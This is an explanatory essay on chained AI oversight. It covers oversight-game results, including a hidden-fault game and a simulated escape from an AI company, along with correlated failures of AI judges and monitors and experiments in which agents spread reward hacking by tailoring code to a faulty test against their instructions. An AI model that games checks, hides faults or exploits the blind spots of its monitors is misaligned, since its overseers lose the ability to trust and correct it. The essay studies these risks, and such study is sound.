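Longer chains are more useful when the gap is wide. With an 800-point gap and the 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and four steps 33%. But none of these chains is close to reliable. For four steps to succeed 99% of the time, each overseer would have to win 99.75% of its games, which requires a lead of about 1,040 points.

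Developers would also need to repeat the process as they built new models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the accumulated risk if any failure means a permanent loss of control. If developers ran one chain a month and each was 99% reliable, the chance of having kept control would fall below one half after 69 months.

### What the four games measured

To estimate real advantages, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, both as the overseer and as the system being overseen. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly against them. In debate, a judge has to pick the side arguing for the correct answer. In the third game, an overseer tries to find a fault that another model has deliberately hidden in a program. In the last, a simulated escape from an AI company, a monitor tries to contain the company's AI system while another model narrates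 events and decides who won.

At an Elo gap of 400, with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults and 9.4% for the escape. Debate looks far better than it is, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The ratings are more informative when compared across models of different general ability. On the main set of debate questions, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge, which is encouraging. On another set, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with ability. In the hidden-fault game, general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than it helped the overseer, mostly because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault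 when a stronger model had written it.

The percentages themselves deserve little weight. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chat replies they prefer, so a pleasant writing style could raise a model's rating without making it a better overseer. According to Engels and colleagues' summary, the 15 models had ratings between 1103 and 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains from those.

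The games differ from real oversight in other ways. The models were instructed to act as adversaries, so the results don't measure how often a model without such instructions would try to evade its overseer. In the escape game, the model acting as narrator put a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma into 12% of the transcripts, so some outcomes may reflect that model's storytelling patterns.

The chain calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins. But a model caught deliberately hiding a fault should not become the next overseer until it has been retrained and tested again, and the calculation doesn't include the chance that retraining fails.

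### When overseers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the overseers fail independently. If they tend to fail together, a chain succeeds more often than the calculation suggests. Two overseers that each succeed 76% of the time will both succeed 58% of the time if their failures are independent, but 76% if they always fail together.

Shared mistakes are more harmful when several overseers check the same work, because each is there to catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare two extreme cases using ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, which is no better than having one safeguard.

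Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI systems safe and considered which of seven conditions might cause each method to fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training shared almost all their weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if judging work is about as hard as doing it. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model's good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. Debate and methods that alter a model's internal representations had largely different weaknesses, so Dung and Mai suggested combining them. They reasoned from the literature and ran no experiments, so their comparison shows where methods might fail together, but not how often they would.

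There is more direct evidence about AI judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The simplest form of the measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

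If the models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Nine AI judges then marked written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An overseer may therefore be most lenient towards models that share its blind spots, which would lower the chance of success at each link of a chain.

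Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Their results are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found strongly shared errors in much newer ones. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A panel of n judges is worth roughly

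n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so these three were worth about 1.4.

Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only 4% of faults. If their misses had a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss 13%, so the second overseer would still help, but much less than an independent one would.

Larger panels don't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about what a sentence implies. On the main set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

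Weaker models can add some independence to a panel because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models in the earlier example reached 93.3% without any small models. A developer therefore has to test a panel on cases with known answers, because neither the accuracy of its members nor their variety is enough alone to predict how well it will do.

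Letting the overseers discuss a case may not help either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts held by individual members. For most models, the groups chose correctly 17–36% of the time. Groups of the best model did so about 85% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An overseer that notices a fault may therefore fail to convince the others.

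### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

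When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in these teams weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat, so Vaid also showed agents an identical cheat and varied what the record showed about it. When the record showed that the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When an added line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it.

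Another experiment added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the behaviour still spread. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the record might have worked better, but Vaid didn't test this.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among the rest, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

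In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did when it had already been accepted. An overseer's warning may come too late to change what other agents do if an automatic check has already approved the work.

These effects are strong, but they come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents used the same model. The cheating also didn't always carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't, but in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

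Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so copying isn't inevitable. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that misbehaviour also seems to have spread between agents in a real incident in 2026, although it isn't clear how strongly.

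Vaid studied agents doing the work, so the experiments don't show that AI overseers become more lenient after seeing others cheat. But the experiments give developers a reason to test models in groups as well as alone. An engineer who tested the phone company's agent by itself might find that it almost never cheats, then put it in a team where it usually cheats.

### Whether delegated oversight is still human

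Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Technology may support them but is not required. By this definition, a person can use an AI overseer as a tool, but a chain of AI overseers that nobody watches is not human oversight, even if it works perfectly.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can have a real role without watching each action. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would lose most of the benefit, but an occasional look at overall patterns would not protect everything she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They propose that she set rules and values in advance and specify when the secretary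 must consult her. Afterwards, she would inspect its records and reasons and revise the rules.

Baum and colleagues draw on two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must depend on the relevant people's reasons, changing if those reasons change. Someone involved must also understand the system well enough to be responsible for what it does. On their account, the head of a group owes an explanation for her secretary's mistakes even if the head wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

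They are discussing one agent and the person it works for, but a defender of chains can extend the argument. On this view, a chain is still human oversight if people set the standard the AI overseers apply, receive reports they can understand, and can replace an overseer that performs badly. The phone company's manager would decide what counts as a wrongful cancellation, read a weekly report on the overseer's decisions, and switch to another model if she was dissatisfied.

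The opposing view is that this leaves her with only formal authority. Suppose she reads in the report that the overseer checked 50,000 cancellations and reversed ten. The agent may be very accurate, or the overseer may be missing nearly all of its mistakes. Even if she understands the report perfectly, she may not know whether to replace the overseer, and a replacement may well miss the same ones. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

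Government ministers and company directors also depend on experts whose work they can't fully check, and we don't usually say their authority is empty. The comparison with people who rely on AI to oversee AI is fair, but ministers can consult experts with different training and rival interests. A manager choosing among leading AI models may have much less variety than you'd expect from the number of companies.

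An experiment can settle part of this dispute. The phone company could give its manager reports from several overseers, including some it knew to be poor, and see whether she replaced the poor ones. If she did no better than chance, her power to replace them would be only formal. If she did well, she would have some real control over the chain, at least for the kinds of fault tested.

The three conditions mostly belong to accountability. A forum can judge conduct against the standard, the reports are the account the forum receives, and replacing an overseer is a consequence. But if only the manager reads the reports and no regulator can demand them, the company is only managing its own software.

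To allow intervention, the chain would have to hold doubtful cancellations and pass them to an employee with the time and knowledge to judge them. Reading a weekly report or replacing the overseer later won't stop a cancellation that the overseer has already approved. Setting a standard isn't intervention either, though the standard can become a preset limit if software enforces it.

None of the three conditions provides redress. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), oversight from above the system scales but detects harm to individuals late. A customer whose account the agent wrongly cancelled would still need a person with the power to restore it, even if every AI overseer in the chain had approved the cancellation.
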